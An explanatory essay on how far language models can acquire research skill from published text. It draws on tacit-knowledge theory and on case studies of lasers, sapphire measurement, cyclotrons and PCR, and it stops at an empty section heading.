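# How much research capability can be learned from published text alone

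## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is an AI system that first learns by predicting text. Its developers train it on a large share of public writing, from journal papers and textbooks to forum posts and computer code. Researchers also rely on much knowledge that they never write down, such as how hard to shake a tube or which odd reading to ignore. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and since the 1950s they have argued about how much of science depends on it. How close a language model can get to doing frontier research depends partly on how much of the skill of research is recorded in published text, and partly on what else the model can learn from.

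In 2009 Lenny Teytelman, a molecular biologist just out of graduate school, was at MIT using a published method for studying single cells under a microscope. The method, from *Nature Methods*, did not work as printed, and he took a year and a half to find that one step was wrong. It called for one microlitre of a chemical where he needed five, and 15 minutes of incubation where he needed an hour, as he recalled in a career profile for UT San Antonio. Because this was a correction to an existing method, not a new one, he had no way to get credit for it and no obvious place to publish it. In *Sharing and Discovering Science Methods*, a ZBW MediaTalk interview about the company he later co-founded, he said that everyone else using the method would either get misleading results or lose a year or two rediscovering the correction.

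A language model in the postdoc's place has been trained on the recipe, including the wrong step, as well as thousands of similar recipes and forum threads in which people complain that theirs failed. That text may be enough to infer the missing correction, or someone may still have to work at the bench until the cells look right.

### What people write down

Published text here means anything public in words, symbols or code, such as papers, textbooks, theses, forum posts and code repositories. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words or symbols, so others can store and copy it without that person's help. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Both definitions follow the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, as quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), an article on how states acquire nuclear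 expertise.

The "perhaps" covers a wide range of knowledge. At one end is Teytelman's five microlitres, which anyone who knew the number could have typed. At the other is the kind that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. Recognising faces is similar. People can tell a familiar face from millions at a glance, but when the British police of Polanyi's day built likenesses of suspects from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, the composite was still only one clue among others. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could say but don't, somatic knowledge is in body and practice, and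 collective knowledge is in a community's shared habits.

What counts as tacit also changes with time. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make PCR work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone who can run it. The skill moved into equipment, not into a text that a reader could learn from, so a model trained on text does not automatically acquire it.

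Knowledge can also be explicit without being published. Teytelman's company, protocols.io, runs a website where scientists keep and share step-by-step methods. By the spring of 2016 its users had written over 2,000 of these and made 800 public, according to Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues (2016), in *Protocols.io*. The rest were explicit, but outsiders could not read them. Much other knowledge stays unwritten because scientists lack a reason to write it down. David Crotty, a publisher who trained as a geneticist, once edited a biology methods journal. In the discussion under his Scholarly Kitchen post *reproducible research a cautionary tale* (2014), he recalled that getting scientists to write up their protocols was "like pulling teeth", even with a peer-reviewed publication as the reward, and that he had to commission nearly everything the journal printed.

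Some of what makes an experiment work is not known to anyone. Crotty knew of at least two laboratories that moved to new universities and could no longer reproduce their own earlier results. After much work, both traced the trouble to slight differences in the ions in the local water. Until then, nobody could have written this down, because nobody knew that the water mattered. They could have learned this only from feedback, which is what a learner finds out by trying something, such as an error message, a failed proof check or a dish of dead cells.

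### How developers make a language model

Developers begin by collecting a very large body of text and splitting it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model itself is a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

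loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

The loss is small if the model gave the actual token a high probability. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

Teytelman's recipe can illustrate that formula, assuming the printed incubation time, "15", is one token. A network that gives "15" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). A network that gives it only 0.1, because it has put most of its probability on the hour that actually works, has a loss of 2.3, and training pushes it back towards the printed mistake. Pretraining fits a model to what people wrote, so the model learns the facts only so far as people wrote them accurately. But other documents give workable times for similar steps, and a network that learns the general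 pattern will predict the whole collection better than one that only memorises pages. Whether the pattern is strong enough to expose a particular error has to be checked case by case.

After pretraining, a model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. So developers train it further, usually starting with example answers that they pay people to write and with people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These data already go beyond published text. A chemist who reliably prefers the sounder of two answers can pass some expertise to a model without being able to explain the preference.

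The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a training program adjusts it according to how well it did. For a programming task, the model might write a dozen solutions. Automatic tests check each one, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make the steps in the passing solutions more probable. The model can learn this way without anyone having written down how to solve the task, as long as there is a way to check the answer, preferably one that is fast and uses few resources.

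Developers also connect models to tools, such as a search engine, a computer that runs code, a proof checker or, in some laboratories, a robot. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. An error message is text, but it was not published anywhere before the model ran the program. A model with tools can make a mistake, detect the error, and try something else, which is most of what Teytelman did for a year and a half.

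"Text alone" therefore describes only the first step, and only loosely, since many developers now mix images and other data into pretraining. Carrigan says people acquire tacit knowledge either through practice or from someone who already has it. Pretraining on documents offers neither. Reinforcement learning is a kind of practice, and models can get far more of it on tasks a computer can grade in seconds than on tasks where grading takes a month of cell culture. A finished model that solves a research problem has drawn on reading, practice and feedback together, so its success does not show how much each contributed. Separating them would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and with and without tools. Outsiders can seldom do this with the strongest models because their developers do not usually release intermediate versions.

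### The parts of research

Research is also too broad to test all at once. Thomson (2015), in *the PhD = acquiring know how*, sets out the common-sense view that a doctorate teaches students to design a credible project, carry it out in a defensible way, write up the results and defend them. Thomson thinks this view omits learning to take part in a field's conversation. It also omits working out what went wrong. Dividing research into six parts fits the evidence about machines better: knowing the literature, choosing a question, designing a test, carrying it out, finding out why it failed, and judging the result.

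Knowing the literature is the skill closest to what pretraining teaches, though it includes knowing which papers to distrust, which people often share in conversation. Choosing a question takes research taste, the skill of judging which untested ideas are worth pursuing. Journals mostly publish ideas that worked, so readers see few of the ideas that experienced scientists dropped after a week, and it can take years to find out whether an idea was good. Textbooks cover much of how to design a test, which means deciding what to measure, what to compare it with and what outcome would count against the idea.

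How hard the test is to carry out depends on the field. The Scholarly Kitchen points out that when an experiment consists of running numbers through a program, releasing the data and code lets anyone repeat it. Repeating an experiment is harder in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials. Mina Bissell, who runs a breast cancer laboratory in Berkeley, wrote that her staff often need months, if not a year, to repeat some of the laboratory's own experiments (Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*). Her staff need this long even though they have the protocols and can ask the people who first did the work.

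Bissell's laboratory also supplies a good example of finding out why something failed, from its collaboration with Kornelia Polyak's group at Harvard. Both groups broke down the same breast tissue by the same protocol and sorted the cells by type, but their results did not match. They spent a year going through every aspect of the process. Comparing the written protocols did not help, as one reader commented under Crotty's article. When the two groups did the experiment side by side, they found that one was stirring the samples vigorously and the other was rocking them fairly gently, according to PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?*. A writer in Science Editor lists three possible causes for a researcher in this position to consider: a wrong published result, a mistake of one's own, and a difference in some detail such as the cell line or strain. All three look the same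 from the outside, but each calls for a different next step.

Experts can disagree when judging a result, even if they are all looking at the same evidence. In 1978 Richard Kociba, a scientist at Dow Chemical, reported liver tumours in 20 of 50 rats that had received a certain dose of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. The US Environmental Protection Agency re-read the same slides in 1980 and found tumours in 29. A team working for the paper industry read them again in 1990 and found tumours in nine. PBS also reports that the team's seven pathologists had to settle some cases by majority vote. The sponsors' interests may partly explain the different counts. But recognising a tumour on a slide is also the kind of skill Polanyi had in mind, one that a student learns beside a teacher and cannot get from a textbook's list of signs.

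A model may do well at one of these parts and badly at another. Evidence that a model can do "research" is therefore hard to use without knowing which part and which field it concerns.

### Learning a skill and passing it on

People often conflate whether a model has learned a skill from text with whether it can teach that skill to a person through text.

The cyclist shows how the answers can differ, because he has the skill but cannot put it into words. Polanyi argued that the teaching of cycling and swimming does not prove such knowledge can be fully told, because instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil must bridge by an intelligent effort of his own. A pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. On this view, good instructions narrow the gap but never close it, and how wide a gap a pupil can bridge depends on the pupil.

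A language model, like the cyclist, might be able to do something without being able to explain it well. It might write working programs, or pick the better of two experiments, but give explanations that don't help a beginner. It might also talk someone through a procedure that it could never carry out, much as a manual may help a competent reader perform an experiment. A test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence about what a person could do with its help. Forecasts of automated research depend mainly on what models can do themselves, whereas the worry that beginners will misuse dangerous knowledge depends mainly on what models can convey to people.

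The measure for the latter is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners finish a task using the internet, and 30 of another 100 finish it using both the internet and a model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of one and a half. The comparison group matters because even a search engine would provide uplift over no help. The choice of task matters as much. If it is so hard that nobody in either group finishes, or so easy that everybody does, the measured uplift in completed tasks is zero, however much the model could have helped.

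A beginner can tell a model what happened and ask what to do next, which isn't possible with a manual. The model therefore gets some of the information a supervisor gets from standing at the bench. But the beginner has to describe the problem first, and Polanyi's difficulty applies to that description as well as to an expert's instructions. Either of the two groups with the breast tissue could have described its problem to an adviser at length, but would probably have left out how the tissue was stirred, because it had no reason to think the stirring mattered.

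## What text can and cannot carry, in theory

How each breast-tissue group stirred its samples is an example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, since anyone in either laboratory could have described it in a sentence. People leave such things out to keep them secret, or because they don't realise what the other person needs to know. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

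Polanyi's cyclist relies on somatic tacit knowledge to keep his balance. Collins thinks people could in principle put this kind of knowledge into words or symbols, and a physicist can write equations for how steering keeps a bicycle upright. But these equations do little for a beginner, who has to react in a fraction of a second and cannot calculate that fast.

People pick up collective tacit knowledge by living or working in a community. Monoskop's *Harry Collins*, describing his 2010 book, gives the rules of a language as an example. Most native speakers cannot state these rules, but they notice at once when someone breaks one. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may yet explain how social life works. The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. He writes that a machine can do much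 of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Researchers have since used his labels to describe what papers leave out about computer code.

A reader of many texts could recover much relational knowledge, because one author may mention what another forgot, but not secrets that everyone keeps. The reader could also get descriptions of somatic skills and advice about them, but not the skills themselves. It is harder to say whether text can carry collective knowledge. Collins's example is awkward for his theory, because language models write grammatical English although no grammarian has listed all its rules. The models learned those rules from the writing of people who followed them without being able to state them. So knowledge that nobody can write down as rules may still be learnable from text, if people's use of it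 shows up in what they write.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on maths tutoring. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o written exchanges in which a pupil had made a mistake, with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model listed steps for responding well. People who had never tutored maths then studied these steps, and their replies scored closer to the experts' than those of people who had studied a guide based on interviews with expert tutors. Each group had about 90 people. But the record of a text tutoring session contains everything the pupil saw, whereas a written record of an experiment omits most of what the experimenter did by hand.

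### What no amount of reading can settle

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the laboratories in some field stir their samples hard (A) or rock them gently (B), and has only their publications to go on. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, is:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the odds of A against B before reading, and the ratio on the left is the odds afterwards. The middle ratio compares how probable the published text would be in each case. If stirrers and rockers would write exactly the same protocols, then P(text | A) = P(text | B), the middle ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. This holds for any number of protocols and any reader, human or machine. The reader may still favour one answer, but only for reasons other than the protocols, such as knowing how fragile the cells are.

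Exact equality is a strict condition, though, and small differences add up. Suppose 2 per cent of papers would report damaged cells if the field stirred hard, and 1 per cent if it rocked gently. A reader learns very little from any one paper. But if the field does stir hard, about 20 in a typical thousand papers will report damage, and a reader who starts at even odds and applies the formula to all thousand will end at about 50 to 1 in favour of stirring.

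The main reply to the formal limit is that different authors leave out different things. If each of 100 authors independently has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning the stirrer speed, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A code repository may also contain a setting missing from the paper, and a forum post may record what went wrong when someone guessed it.

A model would still have to combine information from different documents, and there is some evidence that models can. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on data that implied a fact without stating it, in five tasks. The models could then state the fact without writing out any intermediate reasoning. This worked even in some cases where putting the same examples in the prompt failed. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers called for more realistic ones.

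The calculation for 100 authors fails if they all leave out the same thing for the same reason. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that much laboratory knowledge goes unpublished in this way. Several groups may try a promising battery material and drop it without reporting the failure, so reading more papers of the same kind would not reveal it. The paper cites a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on previously unpublished failed syntheses. The model then chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did.

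The benefit of having more text therefore depends on whether one author left something out or the whole field usually does. More text cannot help with what nobody knows yet, such as the effect of the water in Crotty's example.

### The price of a trial

A learner can try to work out by experiment what a text leaves out, and how long this takes depends on what each trial reveals. For example, a bread recipe might not specify the flour, water temperature, kneading time, rising time or oven setting. If each has four options and only one combination makes good bread, a baker who can judge only the finished loaf may need to try all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the baker can check each choice separately, for instance by feeling the dough after kneading, the baker needs at most 5 × 4 = 20 trials.

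| Choices the baker already knows | What the baker can check | Most trials needed | At one minute each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the finished loaf | 1,024 | 17 hours | Nearly 20 years |
| None | Each choice separately | 20 | 20 minutes | 20 weeks |
| Three of the five, from reading | Only the finished loaf | 16 | 16 minutes | 16 weeks |
| Three of the five, from reading | Each choice separately | 8 | 8 minutes | 8 weeks |

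The baker hardly needs to read if each trial takes a minute, but if each takes a week, reading that settles three of the five choices reduces a hopelessly long project to a few months' work, even though the text leaves the other two unsettled. More ovens would shorten the wait but wouldn't save any flour. The baker can also learn more from each loaf by diagnosing what went wrong. For example, a baker who knows that a dense loaf probably hasn't risen for long enough can work out which choice to change. Books can teach some of this.

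Bisht and colleagues compare how long it takes to test an idea in mathematics and in materials science. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, takes seconds to either accept a proof or return a detailed error showing where it failed. In materials science, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence. A model that has read equally widely in both fields can therefore use testing to fill the gaps in its reading much sooner in mathematics.

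Polanyi doubted that a search of this sort could explain discovery. Plato's *Meno* raises the puzzle of how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is, and Polanyi answered that researchers have a tacit sense of the solution before they find it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts the reply of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that a search needs only a generator that produces candidates and a test that recognises a solution. Simon is right about the bread, because the baker can list all 1,024 combinations and taste the results. But with 20 unwritten choices instead of five, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing them at one minute each would take two million years. The searcher then needs some way of choosing what to try first. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, a trained network makes that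 choice, and nobody can put into words how it chooses. The paper concludes that the test has moved the tacit knowledge into the network's parameters without removing the need for it.

### The octopus

The formal limit concerns particular missing details. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the broader claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by using it. On this definition, understanding an expression means working out i from e, and text contains only the e's.

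They illustrate this with a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, which works well for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it, the octopus can only repeat something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

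Bender and Koller's argument holds for whatever leaves no trace in text. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile, and a model without a camera cannot see that dough is too wet. The argument is weaker for what a reader can work out from text. Bender and Koller deny that more text would help, because people always find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a predictor can also learn a general method. The school method of carrying digits fits on a page and solves all 810 billion sums of two six-digit numbers. A network that has to complete sums it has never seen will have a lower loss if it learns this method. More generally, predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it. For example, a reader who has worked out that a longer catapult arm throws further can better predict a catapult builder's next message.

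The formal limit still applies despite this reply, because training rewards a model for representing a cause only if the cause changes the text. Even then, a shortcut often predicts the text well enough. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a test in which Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, which is the familiar answer for Schrödinger's cat, but that cat is alive when it is put in the box.

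Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java programs could never run one, because it would not have seen what the programs do. Others pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them as tests. That condition looks too strict, because tutorials show a program's output beneath its code and forum posts quote its error messages, and a model that predicts such pages well has to learn something about what programs do. Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, so it does not cover current models that have been through reinforcement learning.

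### Talking physics without doing it

Collins's own career is evidence of how much a person can learn about a field through language without doing the work. He began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists, who look for faint ripples in space and time, in 1972, soon after studying laser builders for *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly all their conferences. He and Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist, call what he gained interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field that comes from talking with its practitioners rather than practising it. "I can talk it, but I can't do it," he says in Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*.

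Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two tests of that fluency. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine others in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he took a longer test with eight new questions, worth up to 32 points in total. Gravitational-wave physicists graded the answers, giving their colleagues an average of 27 and Collins 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as those colleagues averaged 19, and two social scientists averaged 17.

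These results count against the view that a learner must handle the apparatus to talk sensibly about it, and to that extent they favour language models. But they concern only Collins, who was unusually well connected, and the judges saw only his written answers. He could not do the calculations, contribute to papers or help build the detectors. He had learned mainly from conversation, in which physicists could correct him on the spot.

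One of Collins's mistakes in 2015 suggests that reading might have helped him more than he acknowledges. Asked why engineers might put a future detector underground, he answered that this would avoid disturbances from changes in air density, which had been the accepted reason ten years earlier. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins blames the mistake on losing contact with them, but he documents the change by quoting two published articles, from 2000 and 2011, so someone who kept up with the literature could have learned of it.

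Even more, he misses knowing whom to take seriously. When the first detection of gravitational waves set off many emails in September 2015, he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 senders among the messages he had saved. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

### Collins on language models

Collins and Thorne base much of their case against language models on experts' judgment about which work to take seriously. They argue that new science begins as talk within small, closed groups of experts, and that models learn only from what people write down later. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper in which a physics professor attacked their method of detection. The physicists declined to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and the same few people seemed to be citing one another.

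Collins and Thorne say scientists learn to make such judgments mostly through conversation. But citations and publication records are public, and they accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They object that such statistics would also screen out radical new ideas. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of their training data supported than from sources it contradicted, so text can teach some distrust. Published text can still miss what scientists say privately. When Collins told one physicist in 2015 that an argument in the emails was very weird, the physicist agreed, then added that it was "perhaps not so weird" considering who had made it. Readers can't recover opinions like that if they never affect what people publish or cite.

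The tests that Collins and his co-authors have run on models are less persuasive than the theory. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models to write a journal paper about a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not detect such a heavy black hole. These failures are poor evidence about tacit knowledge, because the limit on neutron stars is explicit textbook knowledge and the models were asked to write up the discovery, not to check it.

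In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes. One box holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the third box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching, but all ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

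Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve this version of the puzzle once people have discussed it in print, and they would attribute the improvement to the new text rather than to better reasoning. A later success on the same puzzle would therefore not show whether they are right. Testing their explanation requires unpublished puzzles. It also requires current models, because models have improved a great deal since April 2025.

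Collins and Thorne also write that models fail on new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. That is no longer true. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open question about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Many people had written about the conjecture, but no text contained the answer. Reinforcement learning may have contributed as much as reading. Collins and Thorne do allow for exceptions in fields where researchers agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles, and mathematics may be one such field. But anyone can check this counterexample with a short calculation, which may explain the success better than mathematicians' agreement on procedures does.

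## Studies of scientists learning a technique from one another

In the early 1970s, Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Success was easy to check, because a laser either produces a beam or it doesn't. The electric current that powers a gas laser has to spread evenly through the gas, but at high pressure it tends to jump across as a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this with pulses too short for a spark to form. Its staff first ran such a laser in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970.

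The TEA laser also suited a study of learning because it cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A laboratory that struggled for months was therefore probably missing something other than money. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, by asking each for the names of others. He later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He interviewed members of all twelve in depth but doesn't say how many people he interviewed.

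Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports to help, and several had tried. They mainly learned from papers who had done what. A member of the Origin laboratory said an article always proves that its authors succeeded, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. In four of the twelve such transfers Collins mapped, somebody moved for a long period. Two interviewees described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. A language model that has read every paper is in much the same position as someone like that, though two failures are limited evidence.

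Visits often failed too, because the people who had built the lasers did not fully understand them. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his device worked. Another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant, and a visitor from Origin noticed this only because of his previous experience.

One source laboratory also handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and wrongly gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, while two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly by hand and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. The struggling laboratory needed to know that precision hardly mattered, rather than to gain more skill, and Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months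 and £2,000.

### Measuring sapphire

Twenty-five years later he followed a harder case. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors were interested in sapphire for their mirrors because it rings for a long time once something sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time its vibration takes to fall to half its original size is:

t = Q × ln 2 / (πf)

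A group at Moscow State University had reported values of Q up to 400 million for about 20 years. For small crystals vibrating 40,000 times a second, that means the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia had tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, which means a halving time of less than five minutes. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, points out that poor technique drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading, while few errors raise it. A high reading is therefore good evidence of skill, as a working laser is.

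Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after about 90 hours' work in a week they measured a Q above 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

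The experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. The Glasgow group had known this much, but had not learned the following from the published accounts:

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What Checkhov did | Easy to put into words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Tempted to accept a value after a morning of similar readings | Made tiny changes for days before believing it | Yes |
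| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before every run | Pumped for half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final run | Yes |
| Length of thread | Long, as in a full-size detector | As short as possible | Yes |
| Material | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for final measurements | Yes, except how far to polish |
| Grease on the thread | A commercial laboratory grease | A trace of lard, or grease from his own skin | The type, but not the amount |

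They also learned how much care to take in adjusting the clamp that held the thread. Some of this was already in a book by the Moscow group, which recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a diagram with a very short thread, which readers could easily take for a simplified drawing. So a reader could have found two of the clues without knowing that they mattered. Collins has since put most of the table into print.

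The amount of grease is harder to convey. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by the faint band the grease left on the crystal, and blamed a disappointing reading on using slightly too little. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread behind his ear to grease it, but when the Glasgow group copied him they found that this worked only with some people's skin, and their notebook recorded whose grease they had used. Perhaps someone could have weighed the grease or photographed the band, but nobody needed to because they could learn by watching.

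The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to continue. A few days in Moscow convinced them that the Russian results were real, although they had not seen a high reading there. Collins suggests that papers include a sentence or two on how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that readers know how long to persist before concluding that the original result was wrong.

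### Cyclotrons and PCR

Physicists in the 1930s learned to build cyclotrons in a similar way. Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron at Berkeley, using a magnet to bend charged particles into widening circles while an electric field accelerated them. His group published many papers about it, but Dennis writes that other builders often could not get one working without one of Lawrence's students. According to Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School*, almost every cyclotron laboratory in 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley. Frédéric Joliot tried to build one on his own in Paris, but he made mistakes with the magnet and had to ask for help. Japanese physicists copied everything they had seen at Berkeley, even the makeshift repairs.

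Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science* gives examples of what Lawrence's group learned by trial. Lawrence and his student Stanley Livingston put a grid across the opening of an electrode to guide the particles, but found that the beam was stronger without it. Livingston also took great care to make a magnet's field uniform, then found that the beam improved when he made the field uneven with thin pieces of iron. Physicists can now explain both effects in a few lines, so a later builder could have learned them by reading.

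The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, once needed "golden hands", meaning unusual manual skill. Each cycle of heating and cooling can at most double the DNA, and small differences in how well each cycle works compound into a large difference in the result. If a fraction e of the strands copy successfully in each cycle, n cycles multiply the DNA by (1 + e)ⁿ. Thirty perfect cycles give about a billion copies of each original, but thirty cycles at 80 per cent success give only about 46 million.

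Kary Mullis, a chemist at Cetus, had the idea for PCR, a method of copying DNA, in April 1983 and saw the first faint sign of success that December. His colleagues did not get reliable results until November 1984, according to Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development*. The heat of each cycle destroyed the copying enzyme, so the experimenter had to keep adding more. Cetus scientists then removed this step by switching to an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. In November 1987 a joint venture began selling a machine that did the heating and cooling, along with kits of ingredients. In 1991 alone, more than a thousand papers cited the original PCR publications.

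So people wrote down some of the early skill in PCR, and built some of it into the enzyme, the machine and the kit. But Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed scientists, technicians and forensic workers for *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, and concluded that PCR was standard in many settings but still "often problematic" in others.

### Other reasons for failing to copy

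The main evidence for tacit knowledge in these studies is that people with the papers failed and people with personal contact succeeded. But secrecy can produce the same pattern. Some laser builders let visitors see only part of their equipment, or answered questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins blurs the distinction by counting secrets as tacit knowledge. Secrecy cannot explain the transformer case, though, because the owners did not know that the transformer mattered, and it does not fit the case of Checkhov, because he was trying to help.

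A lack of money, effort or good materials can also look like a lack of skill. The Liverpool cyclotron took from late 1935 to July 1939, although Lawrence had offered drawings and two men trained at Berkeley worked on it. Brown (1996), in *Liverpool and Berkeley*, quotes letters in which James Chadwick, who ran the project, complained about late parts. In April 1938 he was still waiting for the vacuum chamber, a year after sending the manufacturer the final drawings. He also had to use some of his Nobel Prize money to pay the bills. Lawrence's generosity complicates the wider cyclotron evidence too, because most builders will take freely available help whether or not they could manage without it.

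The sapphire story has a similar weakness. Between Checkhov's visits, the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions on a crystal he had left them, and never got above 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said, so those three weeks are not evidence that the group lacked skill. The later success with American sapphire counts against the idea that the Russians just had special crystals. Whether the visits were necessary is less clear, because an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. In the laser study, too, a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. Personal contact clearly saved time in both cases, but neither case shows that skilled people could never have managed without it.

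The numbers are also small, and Collins does not say how many laboratories tried to build the laser from written sources alone. If five tried and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, since at that rate all five would fail about one time in 20. Laboratories that could telephone Origin also had little reason to keep trying with the papers alone.

Collins also chose a case that favoured his conclusion, as he admits. The laser was so new that few builders had learned the necessary skills in their training, and little useful had been written about it. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it but began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements, and when Collins wrote, he did not know whether the laboratory would succeed. His result may therefore not apply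 to an established technique with decades of manuals, but it remains relevant to frontier research, where techniques are usually new.

### Extracting experts' rules with a language model

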